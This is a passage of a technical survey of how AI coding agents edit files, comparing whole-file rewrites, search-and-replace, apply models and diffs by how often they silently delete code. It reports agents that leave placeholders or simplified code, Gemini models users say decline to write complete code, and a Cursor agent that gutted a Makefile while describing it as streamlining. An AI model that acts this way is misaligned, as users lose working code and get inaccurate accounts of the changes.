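corruption = coverage − s

where s is now the reconstruction score. Suppose a ledger of 100 entries comes back with 90 and scores 0.75. Coverage is 0.90, so deletion accounts for 0.10 of the loss and corruption for 0.15. The researchers applied this method to the 38 domains where such a count made sense.

Deletion accounted for 70–73% of the loss in two weak models, GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, but only 22–27% in Claude 4.6 Opus and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. GPT 4o lost about 85 points, roughly 60 from deletion and 25 from corruption. Claude 4.6 Opus lost about 27, with 6 or 7 from deletion and 20 from corruption. These breakdowns are rough because the totals cover all 52 domains and the shares only 38, but they suggest that the stronger model deleted far less and corrupted almost as much. The comparison probably understates the stronger model's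 advantage on corruption a little, since a model that has deleted most of a document has less left to corrupt.

An element count misses several kinds of deletion. If a model drops ten ledger entries and invents ten others, the total doesn't change and the whole loss appears as corruption. The same happens when something disappears from inside an element. *The Last Mile Is the File* (Wu and Wu, 2026) describes two such cases from a test of agents on Office files. In one file, an agent changed a deadline to 30 days after acceptance, as requested, but omitted an existing condition that the invoice had to be compliant. In another, an agent replaced an averaging formula with its current value, so the cell still showed the right number but would no longer change with the data.

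The measured loss can also be too high. If a syntax error keeps the program from reading some entries, they could count as deleted even though the text is still there.

Counting failures instead of elements gives a different picture of the weak models. The researchers labelled individual failures by type and treated two types, lost content and truncated output, as deletion. Deletion made up 35% of failures overall, ranging from 28% for Claude 4.6 Opus to 43% for GPT 4o. This count ignores the size of a failure, so a truncation that removes half a file counts the same as a small error in a sum. GPT 4o's share was much higher in the element count, which would make sense if its deletions were fewer but larger than its other errors.

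A document can lose meaning while losing almost no text. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) reports that as a model repeatedly paraphrased medical text, a growing share of the results sounded more certain than the source. A reader could easily overlook a missing "may", and a check on file size would not catch it. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) examines how repeated translation distorts information, for example when a small Llama model repeatedly translates a news article from English to Thai and back.

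### Why tools did not help

An agent with tools shouldn't have to regenerate a whole document. Laban and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with four GPT models in a simple harness, and all four did worse than they had without it. The last two columns show how the models made their changes. On a few tasks, they used both methods.

| Model | Score without tools | Score with tools | Tasks done by writing files | Tasks done by running code |
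|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 71.5 | 68.3 | 49% | 45% |
| GPT 5.2 | 66.1 | 63.4 | 47% | 39% |
| GPT 5.1 | 60.5 | 52.1 | 81% | 15% |
| GPT 4.1 | 49.5 | 40.4 | 75% | 10% |

The harness had tools for reading, writing and deleting files, running Python code and ending the task. It had no search-and-replace tool and no way to name a function or section to change. The writing tool took the complete contents of a file, so a model that used it could accidentally drop or change any line, just as it could without tools. To change one passage without rewriting the rest, the model had to write a Python script.

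The two models that wrote most of their files by hand scored 8 to 9 points lower with tools than without, while the two that used code more often scored about 3 points lower. This fits the idea that rewriting caused the losses, but the models that used more code were also newer and stronger, so the experiment can't show which difference explains their smaller losses. Most of the gap was already there after the first round trip. For GPT 5.4, it was 5.1 points after two interactions and 3.2 after 20.

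The researchers suggest that using tools lengthened the models' input. All four models read two to five times as many tokens with tools as without them, even though they could leave distractor files unopened and mostly did.

The tasks were also a poor fit for small edits. Splitting a ledger by category moves every entry to a new file, and quoting each one in a search-and-replace call would mean copying all of them anyway. The natural safe method is for the model to decide where each entry belongs and then use a script to move them. DELEGATE-52 therefore provides little evidence about which edit format is safest for a small change, such as adding a timeout to one function.

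Tools did help in another test with long outputs. Metzger (2026), in *When Do Agents Help?*, had a model match passages of an English translation to segments of classical texts, and the output had to reproduce the supplied English exactly. On ten long texts, a single call recovered 71% of the matches that human editors had made. An agent recovered 84%, and 92% after a second model reviewed its work. When Metzger split the texts into chunks, all three methods reached about 93%, so much of the difficulty came from length. Metzger used the editors' matches to decide where to split the texts, so anyone without such matches would need another way to do it.

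### The researchers' reply and newer agents

The researchers responded to the debate over their paper in Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, which was online by May 2026. They described DELEGATE-52 as a stress test and said that their harness did not represent production systems, which can reduce such losses through verification and specialised tools. The note includes no measurements of production systems. It reports an average loss of less than 1% for Python, compared with 19–34% for strong models across all domains.

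DELEGATE-52 also has no human baseline. *WordInferBench* (Ding, Park and colleagues, 2026), which tests formatting changes to Word documents, does include one. Given complete instructions, nine people got every requested attribute right in 50% of tasks, compared with 62.9% for the best agent. These formatting tasks are quite unlike merging a ledger, but the result shows that people also make mistakes in tedious edits.

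Current models would probably do better than the ones in Laban and colleagues' paper. The newest of those, GPT 5.4, is from March 2026, and OpenAI's models had improved from 14.7 to 71.5 on the benchmark in the 16 months before that.

In September 2026, Wu and Wu tested a later version of Codex with a model labelled gpt-6-sol. Their benchmark checks whether an agent makes the requested change and leaves everything else alone, but each task is a single job rather than a long series of edits. On 50 easy tasks, Codex made every requested change correctly but failed the full check in eight, each time because a hidden worksheet had become visible. Nobody had asked for that change, but it deleted nothing. On 70 harder tasks, Codex got all the requested content right in 49, but five of those failed because of changes elsewhere.

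The hardest 50 tasks required consistent updates to a spreadsheet, a presentation and a text document. The three agents tested, Codex, WorkBuddy and Doubao, passed none of them. In all 49 sets of readable files that Codex delivered, the text outside the requested changes failed at least one check. Codex may not have damaged all 49, because the checks can reject wording that a person would accept, and nobody had reviewed the results by hand.

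## Whole-file regeneration

In Laban and colleagues' main experiment, the models wrote out every changed file in full. This format, whole-file regeneration, is the simplest one a harness can offer. Aider's *GPT code editing benchmarks*, an account of early tests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, describes a typical version. The model gives the file's name and then a complete updated copy in an ordinary code block, and the harness saves the block's contents over the old file. Other agents pass the complete file to a file-writing tool.

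Suppose the request is again to "add a timeout parameter to refund" in payments.py. The model has read all 23 lines and writes this:

```
import audit
import gateway

def charge(payment_id, amount):
    request = {"type": "charge", "id": payment_id, "amount": amount}
    result = gateway.send(request)
    audit.log(request, result)
    return result

def refund(payment_id, amount, timeout=30):
    request = {"type": "refund", "id": payment_id, "amount": amount}
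    result = gateway.send(request, timeout=timeout)
    audit.log(request, result)
    return result
```

All 16 lines the model wrote are correct, including the new `refund`, but it stopped too early and left out `void`. The harness saves the file and reports success, and nothing fails until another part of the program calls `void`, perhaps weeks later.

All 23 lines were at risk, but the output contains no explicit deletion for the harness to check. *How Should Diffusion Language Models Edit Code?* (2026) compares edit formats by which decisions each makes explicit, and classes the decisions in a whole-file rewrite as latent in the generated text.

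### What a harness can check before saving

Harnesses run some checks on whole-file writes, but most of these don't detect what the new version leaves out. According to *Replace*, the documentation of one file-writing tool, the tool refuses to overwrite a file that the agent hasn't read or that has changed on disk since the agent read it. In koda_core's *validate.rs*, the agent must set an explicit option before it can overwrite an existing file. That program lists a search for placeholders among its checks for small edits, but not among those for whole-file writes.

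The coding agent Roo Code has a more direct check. Version 2.1.14 began rejecting whole-file writes with truncated output when diff editing was switched on, and version 2.2.21 improved the check by using the file's predicted length. But length is a crude signal. Losing `void` and the blank lines above it shortens payments.py by 30%, while losing one audit line shortens it by only 4%. A deletion the user wanted also shortens the file.

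Some of these checks would have had trouble detecting the deletion described in *AI replaces entire file instead of editing it*. On 15 June 2026, a Cursor agent cut a Makefile to about 31 lines, removing the shortcuts for installing, building, testing and deploying the project, for Redis, and for local migrations. The remaining file was a complete, working Makefile for database migrations over an SSH tunnel. Developers had to type the underlying commands themselves until someone restored the old contents by hand and merged in the new shortcuts.

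Requiring the agent to read a file before writing to it would have helped only if the agent had never read the old Makefile. A length check could have flagged the loss of 72% of the file's lines, though the commit message described the change as streamlining, which normally shortens a file. The user proposed that Cursor list the removed and added shortcuts and ask for confirmation. That list would have been much easier to review than the 62-file commit.

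### How the risk grows with length

The calculation for copied lists of numbers also applies to tokens. If a model copies each one correctly with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that all n come out right is

q^n

The table applies this to two output lengths from a benchmark of seven edit formats.

| Tokens written | q = 0.999 | q = 0.9999 | q = 0.99999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 543 | 58% | 95% | 99.5% |
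| 11,530 | 0.001% | 32% | 89% |

At one error per 10,000 tokens, a model nearly always produces the shorter output intact but usually makes at least one error in the longer one. To get the longer output right 99% of the time, it could make only about one error per 1.1 million tokens, compared with one per 54,000 for the shorter output.

Yann LeCun used the same formula in 2023 to argue that language models were doomed to fail at long outputs. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, replied that it wrongly treats all tokens alike and all errors as independent. They cite measurements suggesting that only 5–10% of tokens depend on distant context. They call these key tokens and give them their own error rate:

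P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k · (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

Here k is the number of key tokens, e_key is their error rate and e_non is the much lower rate for the rest.

Unequal error rates alone don't improve the odds of a perfect output. Suppose 5% of the 11,530 tokens are key, about 577, and all the errors fall on them at a rate of 0.2%. The average is still one error per 10,000 tokens, and the chance of a perfect output is 0.998^577, again about 32%. The odds improve only if the number of key tokens, k, grows more slowly than the output. Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesise that it does, but acknowledge that nobody has measured k and both error rates together on one benchmark. Their hypothesis is more plausible for an essay, which may depend on a limited set of facts, than for a copied file. Each new function or constant in a file is something else the model can get wrong, so k probably grows with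 the file.

Clustering makes a bigger difference. After a serious mistake, a model tends to continue consistently with it, so one mistake can lead to many wrong or missing tokens. Suppose the average is still one lost token per 10,000, but tokens always disappear in blocks of 50, roughly the size of `void`. A deletion then occurs once per 500,000 tokens on average, and about 98% of the 11,530-token outputs are intact, but each deletion removes a whole function. Laban and colleagues' results looked more like this, with many round trips almost intact and most of the loss in a few large failures. Calculating q^n from an average error rate therefore underestimates the share of perfect files and doesn't show how badly the others are damaged. Reproducing more unchanged text still creates more chances to lose some.

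### Placeholders

Aider's test for placeholders used a version of GPT-4 Turbo from November 2023. The model left placeholders in only two or three of Aider's usual 133 small exercises. Aider's developer therefore wrote a script to search nine popular Python projects for long methods inside much larger classes, which produced the 89 refactoring tasks. In each task, the model had to turn the method into a standalone function, which is essentially a cut and paste but required the model to write out the method's whole body again.

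The test counted the nodes in the code's syntax tree, which represents the code's structure. To pass, the file had to be valid Python, the new function had to have about as many nodes as the old method, and the class had to shrink by about that number. A model that replaced the method's body with a comment would fail, but the test didn't check whether functions outside the class were still there.

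Aider compared its existing search-and-replace format with unified diffs, which mark each line as unchanged, removed or added.

| Result on the 89 tasks | Search-and-replace | Unified diffs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, tasks passed | 20% | 61% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, tasks with placeholders | 12 | 4 |
| GPT-4 of June 2023, tasks passed | 26% | 59% |

The developer argued that diffs are usually read by programs, so the format led the model to write precise data instead of informal notes to a person. Telling the model that the user was blind or would tip $2,000 made the scores worse.

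Fewer placeholders can't explain most of the improvement in the pass rate. GPT-4 Turbo failed about 71 tasks with search-and-replace, and at least 59 of those had no placeholder. Unified diffs raised the number of passes by about 36 but removed placeholders from only eight tasks. The rest of the gain may have come from edits that applied correctly more often. The test did not include whole-file regeneration, but it shows that placeholders can also appear in the new text of a smaller edit, where they can replace less code.

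Users have continued to report the problem. In *[... rest of the file remains unchanged ...]*, a post about a December 2024 version of Cursor, a user wrote that the editor kept deleting existing code and showing that message in its place. *Suggestion for model improvement*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes Gemini 3 inserting heavily simplified code with remarks about what "a real implementation" would do. In *Gemini 3.5 Pro (and Flash sometimes) refuses to produce complete code*, another user thought such placeholders were the model's default behaviour. Both Gemini users said that Claude models did not have the problem. Their complaints are mainly about unfinished new code, which deletes nothing unless it overwrites a working version. The posts suggest that placeholders persisted after GPT-4 Turbo, but they can't show how common placeholders are in current models.

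### Apply models

Some tools use placeholders deliberately. A large model writes a sketch containing only the new code and comments that stand for the rest, and a smaller, faster apply model merges the sketch with the old file and writes out the result in full. For payments.py, the sketch might be:

```
# ... existing code ...

def refund(payment_id, amount, timeout=30):
    # ... existing code ...
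    result = gateway.send(request, timeout=timeout)
    # ... existing code ...
```

The apply model has to replace the first comment with the imports and `charge`, the second with the line that builds `request`, and the third with the end of `refund` and all of `void`. If it fails to fill in the third comment, the file loses the audit line and `void`. Relace, which sells an apply model, counts this kind of deletion as one of three kinds of merging error, along with invalid syntax and code that was not in the sketch.

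The sketch can also cause a deletion. Suppose the large model writes `return result` directly after the `gateway.send` line, with no comment between them. The apply model could take this as an instruction to remove the audit line. Morph, another vendor, warns in its instructions for large models that if they leave out the comment, the apply model "may inadvertently delete these lines". An accidental omission can look exactly like an intended deletion, because the large model deletes a block on purpose by writing the blocks before and after it with nothing between them.

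The extra model is attractive because it is fast. Cursor announced full-file edits at 1,000 tokens per second in May 2024, according to its list of research posts, and Relace gives an average of 4,300. Generating 11,530 tokens would take about 12 seconds at Cursor's speed and 3 seconds at Relace's. Much of the speed comes from speculative decoding, in which a fast model proposes tokens and a stronger one checks them. Microsoft's *Smarter AI Edits in Visual Studio Copilot* (2025) reports that speculative decoding made generation two to three times faster. Microsoft had previously used fixed rules to place Copilot's suggestions in a file, which succeeded around 50% of the time.

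Copilot then compares the generated file with the real one to work out which edits to make. This comparison finds missing lines but doesn't determine whether the user wanted them removed. In a comment on Microsoft's post, Andreas Saurwein complained that Copilot still removed comments and reformatted code unrelated to the task. Either the model that wrote the suggestion or the merging could have caused this.

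The accuracy figures for apply models are less informative than the speeds. Relace checked 100 merges in five programming languages by hand and found that its model made fewer than half as many errors as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but this is a small test by the seller against an old model. *Cascaded Code Editing* (2026) describes a case in which small models failed to apply a large model's correct sketch for changing two methods. The paper attributes such failures to the difficulty of finding the right places in files thousands of tokens long while leaving everything else unchanged.

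Specialised training can raise q, but the model still has to reproduce every unchanged line. *AiXapply* (2026) presents a 4-billion-parameter model trained on changes from real software projects to merge a snippet and preserve all other content. Its results, compared with reference files, were competitive with those of other methods.

### Where the format works well

A whole-file write needs no anchor, so misquoted code or a wrong line number can't make it fail. Relace puts the rate of formatting errors for diffs and search-and-replace at 10–15% even for the best models, though its documentation dates from the time of Claude 4 Sonnet and the company has an interest in the comparison. Cheng and colleagues say that writing complete code is natural for language models because it resembles their training data.

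Aider's early tests support this for weak models. They used the 133 exercises, each with instructions, a file of unfinished functions and a set of tests. The most reliable format across the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models was the whole file in plain text. With it, the February 2023 version of GPT-3.5 solved 46% of the exercises on its first attempt and the June version solved 39%. With a simple format of original and updated text, the same two versions scored 30% and about 19%. GPT-3.5 often put the entire old file in one half of the edit and the entire new file in the other.

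GPT-4 did about equally well with both formats, and Aider chose the shorter one for it because whole files cost more and took longer. The exercises could not show much about deletion, because their files contained little finished code to lose and the tests checked only whether the new functions worked.

Whole-file regeneration makes most sense for short files and broad rewrites. At q = 0.9999, a file of 200 tokens, about the size of payments.py, is intact 98% of the time. When nearly every line has to change, there is little to preserve, and a search-and-replace edit would have to include the old text as well as the new. For small changes to existing files, developers increasingly prefer other tools. Gemini CLI, for example, has steered its models towards the edit tool since version 0.43.0, released in May 2026.

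### The Flutter/Dart study

The strongest recent result in favour of whole files comes from *Diffs vs. Whole Files* (Andrejev, 2026), which used Dart code written for Flutter, a toolkit for building apps. Andrejev used two small models, one of about 98 million parameters trained from scratch and Qwen2.5-Coder with about 500 million. One copy of each model learned to write the complete new file, which Andrejev calls direct generation, and another learned to apply up to 20 search-and-replace edits in sequence. All the training examples came from the same 14,600 tasks.

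Andrejev then gave each model about 1,790 new tasks and checked the results with Dart's static analyser, a kind of linter.

| Share passing the analyser | Whole file | Sequence of edits |
|---|---|---|
| 98-million-parameter model | 80.2% | 34.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 90.0% | 50.1% |

The edit-trained models did worse even though they were fine-tuned on about ten times as much data. GPT-4.1 also rated whole files higher when it graded the outputs without being told which method produced them. On tasks where both Qwen versions passed the analyser, the whole-file version averaged 4.75 out of 5 for correctness and the edit-trained version averaged 4.36.

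These results provide little evidence about accidental deletion. Andrejev limited training examples to 1,024 tokens, and at that length even q = 0.9999 would leave 90% of copies intact. Some tasks started from an almost empty file. The analyser would also accept a file that had lost a function if nothing left in the file used it.

Part of the gap came from Andrejev's harness, which changed the first match instead of rejecting the edit when the text to replace occurred more than once. Among runs that finished normally, the smaller model passed 57.0% of those with no ambiguous match and 12.3% of those with at least one. For Qwen, the rates were 80.0% and 17.5%.

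Andrejev also compared the methods on only the tasks that the edit-trained model had finished within the limit and without an ambiguous match. The gap fell from 45.5 to 24.9 percentage points for the smaller model and from 39.9 to 12.4 for Qwen. The paper describes the gap as larger after this adjustment, but by its own figures the gap shrank.

The edit-trained models did best on tasks that needed few edits. GPT-4.1 scored them above the whole-file models on roughly 10–18% of tasks with up to six edits and on almost none with 14 or more. The edit-trained models got no compiler or test feedback between edits, so a wrong replacement early in the sequence stayed in the file during all later edits.

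## Search-and-replace edits

Andrejev's harness changed the first match when the text to replace occurred more than once. Search-and-replace is usually stricter, and its protection against deletion depends on that strictness.

### How the edit works

The model gives the harness a passage exactly as it stands in the file and the text that should take its place. Anthropic publishes sample code for this, and its core comes down to a few lines of Python:

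```
n = content.count(old_text)
if n != 1:
    return f"Error: {n} matches"
content = content.replace(old_text, new_text)
```

To add the timeout to `refund` in payments.py, the model could send this as the old text:

```
def refund(payment_id, amount):
    request = {"type": "refund", "id": payment_id, "amount": amount}
    result = gateway.send(request)
```

and this as the new text:

```
def refund(payment_id, amount, timeout=30):
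    request = {"type": "refund", "id": payment_id, "amount": amount}
    result = gateway.send(request, timeout=timeout)
```

The old text covers lines 12 to 14 and occurs once, so the edit goes through. A single match splits the file into three parts, and the harness replaces only the middle one:

before + old + after → before + new + after

The harness itself copies "before" (lines 1 to 11) and "after" (lines 15 to 23), so the edit can delete a line only if the model quotes it in the search text and leaves it out of the replacement.

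The quotation also checks the model's copying, but only in the old text. The model copies line 13 twice, once into each half of the edit. If it omits `"id": payment_id` from the old text, the harness finds no match and leaves the file unchanged, but if it omits it from the new text, the harness saves the damaged line because it has nothing to compare the new text with. The harness accepts a misquotation of the old text only if it matches another passage exactly once. For example, if the model quoted lines 13 and 14 with `"charge"` in place of `"refund"`, the harness would edit the wrong function.

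The developer antirez describes this as a "check and set" operation. It catches both lines that the model has reproduced incorrectly and changes that the user has made since the model read the file. However, the model has to write out the old text for every edit. Line tags, short labels that stand for whole lines, are meant to avoid this.

Anthropic's *Tools reference* describes Claude Code's Edit tool as requiring an exact match, so one wrong space causes it to reject an edit. Since version 2.1.208, newer Claude models can in most cases edit a file they haven't read in the current session. This carries little risk of overwriting unknown text, because the model must still exactly quote the text it replaces.

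### How often harnesses reject an edit

Sweep, which makes a coding agent for JetBrains editors, reports in an undated post, *Decreasing agentic code editing failures with output normalization*, that about 13% of search-and-replace calls failed in production. Tools for reading and searching failed less than 1% of the time. In 77% of the failed edits, the text to be replaced wasn't in the file.

One cause of failed matches was spaces on blank lines. Claude models tended to add them, and the JetBrains editor removed them when it saved the file. When the model later quoted its earlier code with the spaces included, the quote no longer matched the file. Sweep still required an exact match but began removing these spaces from the model's new text and from the conversation history, and the failure rate fell to 8%.

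*SWE-Edit* (Zhang, Pei et al., 2026) measured what share of agents' edit calls to Anthropic's search-and-replace tool went through without a formatting error. The share was 93.4% for GPT-5 on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. On the first 100 of those tasks, it was 82.0% for MiniMax-M2.1, 79.6% for GLM-4.7 and 75.6% for Kimi K2.

A rejected edit deletes nothing, but the agent has to take another turn and often reread the file. Most of the ways that models and developers avoid this extra work put more text at risk of accidental deletion.

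### Quoting more than the change needs

The simplest way to make a quotation unique is to make it longer. Some tools instruct the model to include three to five lines of context on each side of the change. For an edit to lines 12 to 14, three lines of context means quoting lines 9 to 17, which include the audit line in `refund`. Five means quoting lines 7 to 19, which also include the audit line in `charge`. If the model quotes either audit line but omits it from the new text, the harness deletes that line without a warning, because the old text matched exactly.

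The last line of context is easy to omit from the replacement because it serves only to mark the place. Suppose the model first changes the signature of `refund`, then quotes from `result = gateway.send(request)` down to `def void(payment_id):` to identify one of the three `gateway.send` calls. Its replacement includes the new call, the audit line and `return result`, but omits the `def` line. The body of `void` is now at the end of `refund`, after the `return`, where it never runs. The file is still valid Python, but it no longer has a function called `void`.

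Quoting upwards would have been safer. Lines 13 and 14 together are unique and contain no audit line.

### Replacing every match

Claude Code's tool also has a `replace_all` option, which changes every occurrence of the old text. This is useful for renaming a variable throughout a file. Anthropic says that when an edit is rejected for multiple matches, Claude either quotes more context or turns this option on.

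Setting `replace_all` can also turn a requested deletion into a larger one. Suppose a user wants to stop logging refunds. The model quotes `audit.log(request, result)` with an empty replacement, and the tool reports that the text occurs three times. If the model then sets `replace_all`, charges and voids stop being logged too. The exposed region grows from one passage to every matching passage, including any that the model hasn't looked at.

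### Accepting a near match

When the text a model quotes doesn't exactly match the file, some harnesses try looser matching. For example, a copy of the open-source coding agent OpenCode that was online in June 2026 tries nine matching methods in turn, starting with an exact match. Some of the others ignore indentation, treat any run of spaces as a single space, or convert escaped characters.

These differences are mostly harmless, but the third method is much looser. It looks for a block whose first and last lines match the quotation, then compares the lines in between. The similarity of two lines a and b is

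s = 1 − d(a, b) / max(|a|, |b|)

where d is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one line into the other, and |a| and |b| are their lengths. If several blocks qualify, the best one needs an average similarity of at least 0.3. If only one qualifies, the threshold is 0. Since s can't be negative, the tool accepts that block whatever is in the middle, and however long it is.

Suppose the model mistakenly leaves out the audit line when it quotes `refund`. An exact matcher would find no match and reject the edit. This matcher finds a single block that starts with `def refund(payment_id, amount):` and ends with `return result`, and replaces all five lines with the model's new version. That version also lacks the audit line, so the edit deletes a line that the model never quoted.

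An ambiguous quotation can do more damage. When the exact text occurs several times, the code doesn't stop with an error but goes on to the looser methods. Suppose the model wants to add a line at the end of `void` and quotes these two lines, followed by a line break:

```
    audit.log(request, result)
    return result
```

They occur three times. The third method starts looking for the closing line two lines below the opening one, so it skips the `return result` directly underneath and stops at the next one. It selects lines 8 through 16. The quotation has no middle lines to compare, so the similarity counts as 1. The selected block is unique, and the tool replaces it. This deletes all of `refund` and puts the new line in `charge`.

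This example comes from tracing the code by hand, but an OpenCode user has reported a similar loss. A small spacing edit cut a LaTeX document from 453 lines to 266, removing several whole sections before the conclusion. The exact text the model quoted is unknown, so the cause is uncertain. An exact match could not have removed that much text unless the model had quoted all of it.

OpenCode prepares a diff and runs a permission check before it saves the file, so a user who reviews each edit could catch the loss. The tool's result message begins "Edit applied successfully". It also lists any errors found by the language server, a program that analyses code for the editor, but a missing audit line causes no such errors.

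A higher threshold helps only partly, because a similarity percentage measures how much text differs, regardless of how important the difference is. Open Agent Tools Coder's *Source code for oats.tool.edit* describes a tool that accepts the closest block if it is more than 80% similar. The `refund` function has 184 characters, counting line breaks, and the audit line is only 31 of them. By the formula above, a quotation without that line is still 83% similar to the whole function and would pass this threshold.

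### Falling back to the whole file

After several rejections, a model can stop quoting and write the whole file instead. Repeated failures are unlikely to be independent. A model that reads a tab as four spaces, for example, will probably misquote the line again on the next attempt. Three failures in a row are therefore probably more common than 0.2%, which is roughly how often they would happen if each attempt failed independently at Sweep's rate of 13%.

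*How Agent Harnesses Edit Files*, an anonymous survey, lists whole-file replacement as a fallback in every agent it compared and puts its reliability at 100%. That figure makes sense only as the chance that the edit applies. In payments.py, the fallback again puts all 23 lines at risk of unintended deletion to make a three-line change.

Claude Code's documentation says that Claude uses the Edit tool for partial changes, not Write, which overwrites the file. But since version 2.1.228, newer models can also overwrite many existing files without reading them first in the session. Edit makes up for the missing read by requiring the model to quote the text it will replace, but Write has no such requirement, so nothing shows that the model knows what it is about to overwrite.

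The harness can cause a similar switch. In OpenCode's edit tool, if the old text is empty, the new text becomes the whole file, even if the file already exists. A model that leaves the old text empty to add a function would replace the file with that function. In Open Agent Tools Coder, if both exact and approximate matching fail, the write-swap step "rebuilds the file with the best available replacement", so an edit that an exact matcher would have rejected may still change the file.

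None of these sources reports how often agents fall back in this way or what they lose when they do.

### Why the saving in tokens can be small

Search-and-replace should also be cheaper than rewriting a file, but the saving depends on how much the model quotes. If the quotation covers a share f of a file of N tokens, and the new text is about as long as the old, the model writes roughly

2fN tokens

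instead of N. The format stops saving anything once the quotation covers half the file.

*Cascaded Code Editing* compares the formats on Aider's Polyglot benchmark, a set of 225 programming exercises in several languages. The models had two attempts at each exercise and could use error messages from the first attempt in the second.

| Format | DeepSeek-V3 solved | Tokens | DeepSeek-R1 solved | Tokens |
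|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole file | 56.0% | 357,100 | 67.6% | 2.6 million |
| Search-and-replace | 55.6% | 352,500 | 65.8% | 2.5 million |
| Unified diff | 52.4% | 381,200 | 64.0% | 2.8 million |

Whole-file and search-and-replace edits performed almost equally well, differing by one exercise for V3 and four for R1. Search-and-replace saved V3 only 1.3% of its tokens. The researchers attribute this small saving to the "Context Tax", their term for models quoting a lot of surrounding code to make each passage unique, then having to write it again in the new text.

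The exercises probably explain part of this. V3 wrote about 1,600 tokens per exercise in the whole-file format, over one or two attempts, so the files were short. Much of the work was also new code, which has to be written out in any format. The files in the study's training data are longer, at about 3,370 tokens after the edit, and a sketch of the changes averages 294 tokens. An edit that quoted 294 tokens and replaced them with the same number would need 588 tokens, or 17% of the file.

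The study's main proposal is a cascade in which a large model writes such a sketch and a small apply model merges it into the file. With R1 and a specially trained 14-billion-parameter apply model, the share of exercises solved rose from 67.6% to 75.1%. With V3, the share fell from 56.0% to 54.2%.

Like other apply models, this model could wrongly delete or change any line of the file. On test cases from real software changes, training raised the share of its merges with no omissions or extra changes from 55.9% to 83.3%. The remaining 16.7% is not a deletion rate, because it includes merges that missed part of the sketch as well as merges that damaged existing code.

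Search-and-replace had an over-edit rate of 40.1% in the study, meaning that about two in five changed lines differed from the reference solution. This rate combines deleted, added and rewritten lines, so it isn't a deletion rate either. The researchers note that many of the extra changes may be harmless, such as revised comments. The cascade had a lower rate, which the paper gives as 25.6% in one place and 31.6% in another. The study has no corresponding figure for direct whole-file editing, so it can't show which of the two formats loses more.

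### Training a model to choose the format

The best format depends on the edit, so a model could learn to choose it. In SWE-Edit, the main agent describes the change in plain language, and a second model, the editor, reads the file and writes the edit as either search-and-replace blocks or a complete new file. Another model, the viewer, finds the relevant parts of a file for the main agent, so less irrelevant code builds up in its context.

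Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B as an editor on 2,800 examples from real code changes on GitHub. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at the same task and favours those with higher rewards. The reward depended on whether the edited file matched the real one after a program had removed comments and reduced every run of whitespace to a single space:

N(model's file) = N(real file)

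where N is that clean-up. Under this rule, an editor that drops the audit line from `refund` fails to match, so training does discourage deletions of code. But losing a comment or a docstring, the text that documents a Python function, costs nothing. N also removes everything after `//`, which starts a comment in many languages but means integer division in Python. In `total // count`, the editor could lose `count` without affecting the reward.

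The researchers then tested the system on SWE-bench Verified, with GPT-5 as the main agent in every case.

| Who writes the edits | Tasks solved | Edits without format errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 itself, with Anthropic's tool | 69.9% | 93.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, choosing the format | 72.0% | 96.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 68.5% | 68.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on search-and-replace only | 69.4% | 80.2% |
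| Qwen3-8B, trained to choose the format | 69.9% | 81.1% |

The full system with GPT-5-mini solved about ten more tasks than GPT-5 alone and cost 17.9% less. Much of that saving came from the viewer. With the editor alone, the agent solved 71.3% of tasks but cost 10.1% more, because it looked at more code before asking for a change.

Letting the editor choose the edit format made less difference than having a separate editor. The Qwen editor that could choose beat the one limited to search-and-replace by half a percentage point, or two to three tasks. GPT-5's results varied by about that much from run to run. Having the choice did seem to lower costs, by 12%.

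These results don't show whether choosing the format prevents deletions. A task counts as solved if the tests pass, and an edit counts as successful if it has no format errors, so an edit that removes an untested audit line can meet both criteria. A separate test on 500 held-out code changes comes closer to measuring deletions because it also used the strict comparison from training. GPT-5 matched the real file in 44.1% of cases, but GPT-4.1, acting as a judge, accepted 77.2% of its edits as equivalent. Many of the mismatches were therefore probably different ways of writing the same change. The researchers did not count how many mismatches involved lost code.

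## Diffs, line numbers and line tags

In a search-and-replace edit, the model writes each unchanged line in the quotation twice, while in a diff it writes such lines only once. The most common kind of diff is the unified diff, which the version-control program Git prints to show what changed in a file.

### Reading a unified diff

The timeout edit to payments.py looks like this as a unified diff:

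```
--- payments.py
+++ payments.py
@@ -9,9 +9,9 @@
     return result
 
 
-def refund(payment_id, amount):
+def refund(payment_id, amount, timeout=30):
     request = {"type": "refund", "id": payment_id, "amount": amount}
-    result = gateway.send(request)
+    result = gateway.send(request, timeout=timeout)
     audit.log(request, result)
     return result
 
```

The first two lines name the old and new versions of the file. The third is the header of a hunk, which is one changed area, and shows that the hunk covers nine lines in each version, starting at line 9 in both. GNU's definition of the format puts a space before lines common to both versions, a minus before lines to remove and a plus before lines to add. A changed line therefore appears twice, once with a minus and once with a plus.

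To apply the hunk, a patcher (the part of the harness that applies diffs) searches the file for the lines marked with a space or a minus. It then removes the minus lines and inserts the plus lines. The search starts at the hunk's line numbers, but the unchanged context lines determine where the edit goes, as *Automated Semantic Fault Localization in SysML v2* (2026) explains.

### Why forgetting a line is not enough to delete it

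If the model accidentally omits the audit line from this hunk, the old text goes straight from `gateway.send` to `return result`. That sequence doesn't occur in payments.py, so a strict patcher rejects the edit. If the model instead stops copying after the `gateway.send` lines, the hunk has less context and the audit line stays in the file. To delete that line, the model has to write it with a minus sign in front.

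This protection is lost if the model marks all five lines of `refund` for removal and then writes a new version of the function. If the new version omits an audit line, the edit deletes that line, as a search-and-replace edit would.

Strict matching also rejects patches with harmless mistakes. The functions in payments.py are two blank lines apart, so a hunk with three blank lines there doesn't match. Git also rejects a hunk if its header gives the wrong number of lines, even when all the code is right. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) describes a research agent, Ark, that recounts the lines and corrects the header before applying the patch. This repair is low-risk because it doesn't change the code in the patch.

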